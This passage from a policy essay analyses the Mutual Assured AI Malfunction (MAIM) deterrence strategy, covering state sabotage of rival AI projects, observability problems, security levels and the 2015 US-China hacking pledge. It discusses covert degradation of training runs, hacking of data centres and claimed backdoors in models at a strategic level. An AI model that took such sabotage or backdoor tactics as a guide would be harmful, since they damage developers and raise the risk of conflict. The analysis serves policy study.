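Damage on the scale of Stuxnet would therefore delay this developer by about a week. Hidden corruption does more harm, especially if the developer cannot tell which copy was the last clean one. Damaging equipment that is slow to replace causes the longest delay, and large electrical transformers can take more than two years to arrive. But an attack that destroys a substation is much harder to pass off as a fault than one that causes a crash.

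### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, it might build weapons that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance before it could succeed, and a state that expected this would not make the bid.

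The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think that states are already approaching it, because today's AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. They also recommend preserving it. A state worried about a rival's project could take increasingly severe steps:

1. spy on the project to learn what it is doing;
2. sabotage it covertly, for instance by degrading training runs;
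3. attack its data centres openly by hacking;
4. attack the data centres or their power supply physically;
5. threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. To keep this from becoming an accidental war, states would have to explain beforehand what they would respond to and how, and see enough of each other's data centres to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds the condition that states not protect AI projects so heavily that the protection itself looks like a drastic escalation.

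The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

James Fearon doubts that AI could let one country disarm another that guards its nuclear weapons well. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep their controls off any network. Karl Mueller of RAND answers in the same collection that a government may attack because it believes AI could disarm it, even if it is wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly predicts that this fear will grow as AI advances, however uncertain the real danger.

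Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. Raising or lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent, so it is a rough summary of one analyst's judgement.

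### Seeing the danger in time

Deterrence of this kind fails if a state cannot tell what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives several reasons why this may be hard to tell. States can count a rival's chips and data centres from outside, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, American officials said they were surprised by what DeepSeek had achieved with fewer resources. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and the work is spread across many companies and sites.

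Arnold worries that the United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash towards superintelligence, or that it might miss a real dash. Suppose intelligence analysts review 100 suspicious projects, two of which are dangerous. If they recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, they will flag about seven projects. A government that sabotaged all of them would hit about five harmless ones.

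Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, calls the second point circular, because a state would be threatening sabotage over a line it cannot monitor to get the inspections it needs to monitor that line. The state could avoid this circularity by threatening something else its rival values, but that would be ordinary blackmail with a greater risk of war.

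Hendrycks and MIRI also disagree over where the line should be. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people, since each generation could then design a better one. MIRI objects that automation increases gradually, so a developer can approach this point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. And if the final stage took only days or weeks, a rival would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. They add that the line need not be precise, since American generals have deterred attacks on the power grid by hinting at nuclear retaliation without saying exactly what would provoke it.

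The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks because everyone notices a blackout, leaving only Washington's response uncertain, whereas a rival would be unsure whether automated research had happened at all. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would be easier to enforce but would stop a great deal of harmless work, and a government that wants the benefits of advanced AI is unlikely to accept it.

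### Sabotage that fails or starts a war

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a determined developer rather than stop it. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. A short delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for lasting dominance.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in 2025. They argued that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to stop its AI programme, because it would lose about as much by giving the programme up as by having it sabotaged. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

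Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They note that supply chains for AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Delaney adds that Chinese backdoors in American models, or even just claims that they exist, could keep the US military from relying on those models, which would reduce the American advantage without destroying any chips.

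A more serious objection is that successful sabotage might provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the chance of American dominance to that risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

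According to the RAND critique that Mazarr quotes, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack even if nobody had named the strategy. But a government that adopts it has to prepare attacks, and gain and keep access to its rival's data centres. The rival may discover these preparations and mistake them for the start of an attack.

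Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works whether or not the victim can tell who was responsible. That is true of sabotage meant only to cause delay, but not of sabotage meant as a warning, and they expect the early steps to serve as warnings that a rival has gone too far. A developer used to several crashes a day might not recognise the warning as sabotage, let alone know which country was behind it. The attacker could announce what it had done, but would then lose the deniability that made covert sabotage safer than an open attack.

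### Moving the targets

A developer that fears sabotage can spread its chips over many sites, put them underground or keep their locations secret. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy for the United States that combines these measures with a promise of massive retaliation. They admit this would be risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Some of the 2026 alternatives to MAIM recommend protection without seeking dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and prepare defences against whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up technically, watches the other closely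 and hides, disperses and hardens its own systems. He thinks the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes routine.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly, in thousands of steps, so that no single moment gives one country control. If he is wrong, a country that has fallen behind will fear a resilient rival more than a vulnerable one. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states that value being able to disrupt each other might agree to keep their chips in large, visible sites. Companies have their own reason to do so for now, because training across distant sites is slower and harder. But each act of sabotage would give more reason to disperse chips, and every hidden site would make it harder to verify a later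 agreement based on counting compute.

### When good security blinds the other side

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection on the race to artificial general intelligence that the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than the AI itself, since governments will misjudge each other. Strong security prolongs that uncertainty, because a rival's hackers, though a threat to the developer, may be the only people who can tell their government that it is not about to lose everything.

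According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM requires security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, close to where the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states.

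Better security changes a rival's decision about whether to attack in two opposite ways. The first is to discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival became dominant, and would lose 20 through retaliation and risk if it attacked the rival's project. If the attack is sure to work, the government gains by attacking whenever it puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 20 per cent. If better defences halve the attack's chance of success, that threshold rises to 40 per cent.

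But the defences also keep out the government's spies. With spies inside the project, the government might have known that the chance was only 5 per cent and not attacked. Without them, it might assume 50 per cent and attack, even though the attack is now less likely to work. If the defences cut the attack's chance of success to one in five, attacking would never be worthwhile. On these figures, the most dangerous defences are those that keep out spies but not a determined saboteur, and a developer may pass through that stage as it moves from weak security to SL5. But if spies found a real breakthrough, the government would attack sooner.

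One answer is to accept that the rival will see less. It could still learn from satellites, published research and the models on sale, but it could no longer strengthen its own programme through theft. This is close to what Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller want, and it suits a government that expects slow progress.

Under agreed monitoring, a developer would close its network to hackers and share selected facts instead, such as chip inventories and records of training runs. This would reveal less than a break-in and let the developer protect its weights properly. But most of the necessary technology is unfinished, and information a rival offers is less convincing than information stolen from it. Arnold warns that a state might try to avoid sabotage by spreading false reports that understate its progress. Such reports could also mislead spies.

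A third option is to secure the network but leave other activity visible. SALT I barred both superpowers from deliberately hiding missiles from each other's satellites. Under a later treaty, START I, the United States cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could see them. An AI developer could similarly build above ground, leave its power lines and cooling equipment uncovered, and announce its largest training runs.

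Keeping buildings visible to rivals looks better than leaving networks weak on purpose. A network open to Chinese intelligence is also open to other capable services, and an intruder who can read a progress report may be able to copy the weights. Stolen weights might calm the thief by narrowing the gap between the two countries, but they would give the victim more reason to race ahead. AI agents are also giving small groups abilities that used to require a state, so it is getting harder to leave a network weak enough for a rival state to enter but strong enough to keep others out. Visible buildings reveal the size of a programme without exposing its models. However, they cannot show whether the people inside have found a much better method, which is the breakthrough a nervous government would fear most.

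### The 2015 pledge on commercial espionage

The United States and China have agreed once to limit hacking, in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of business secrets to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, so it would have allowed the NSA's operation against Huawei if the White House was telling the truth about the operation's purpose.

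The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the intrusions it saw from Chinese groups had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of Chinese hackers, including the indictment of five army officers in May 2014. Its figures covered only the intrusions it detected, and some groups may simply have become more careful. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that Chinese hackers had tried to hack American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the agreement.

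In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the pledge. A month later the United States charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into dozens of companies, in a campaign that had continued after 2015. China denied the accusation. The pledge probably contributed to a lull of a year or two, but there is little reason to think it changed what China wanted.

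The distinction between commercial and national-security spying would be even harder to apply to AI than it was to other technologies in 2015. People could at least argue then about whether a stolen solar panel design had any military use. A frontier model can serve a company, an army and an intelligence agency at once, so a government that stole one could always say it did so for national security.

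A narrower promise might forbid sabotage but allow spying, as Mazarr's proposed commitment would. This would preserve the reassurance that spies can provide. But an intruder who can read a training system's records can often change them too. A company that finds a foreign program on its servers cannot tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, which is also why Volt Typhoon alarmed American officials before it had damaged anything.

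Threats may have mattered as much as promises in 2015, since the United States was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would keep the detailed plan secret and publish a shorter, vaguer warning. Such a policy would be hard to combine with MAIM, because a government that promised to punish any sabotage of its own data centres could not easily claim a right to sabotage its rival's.
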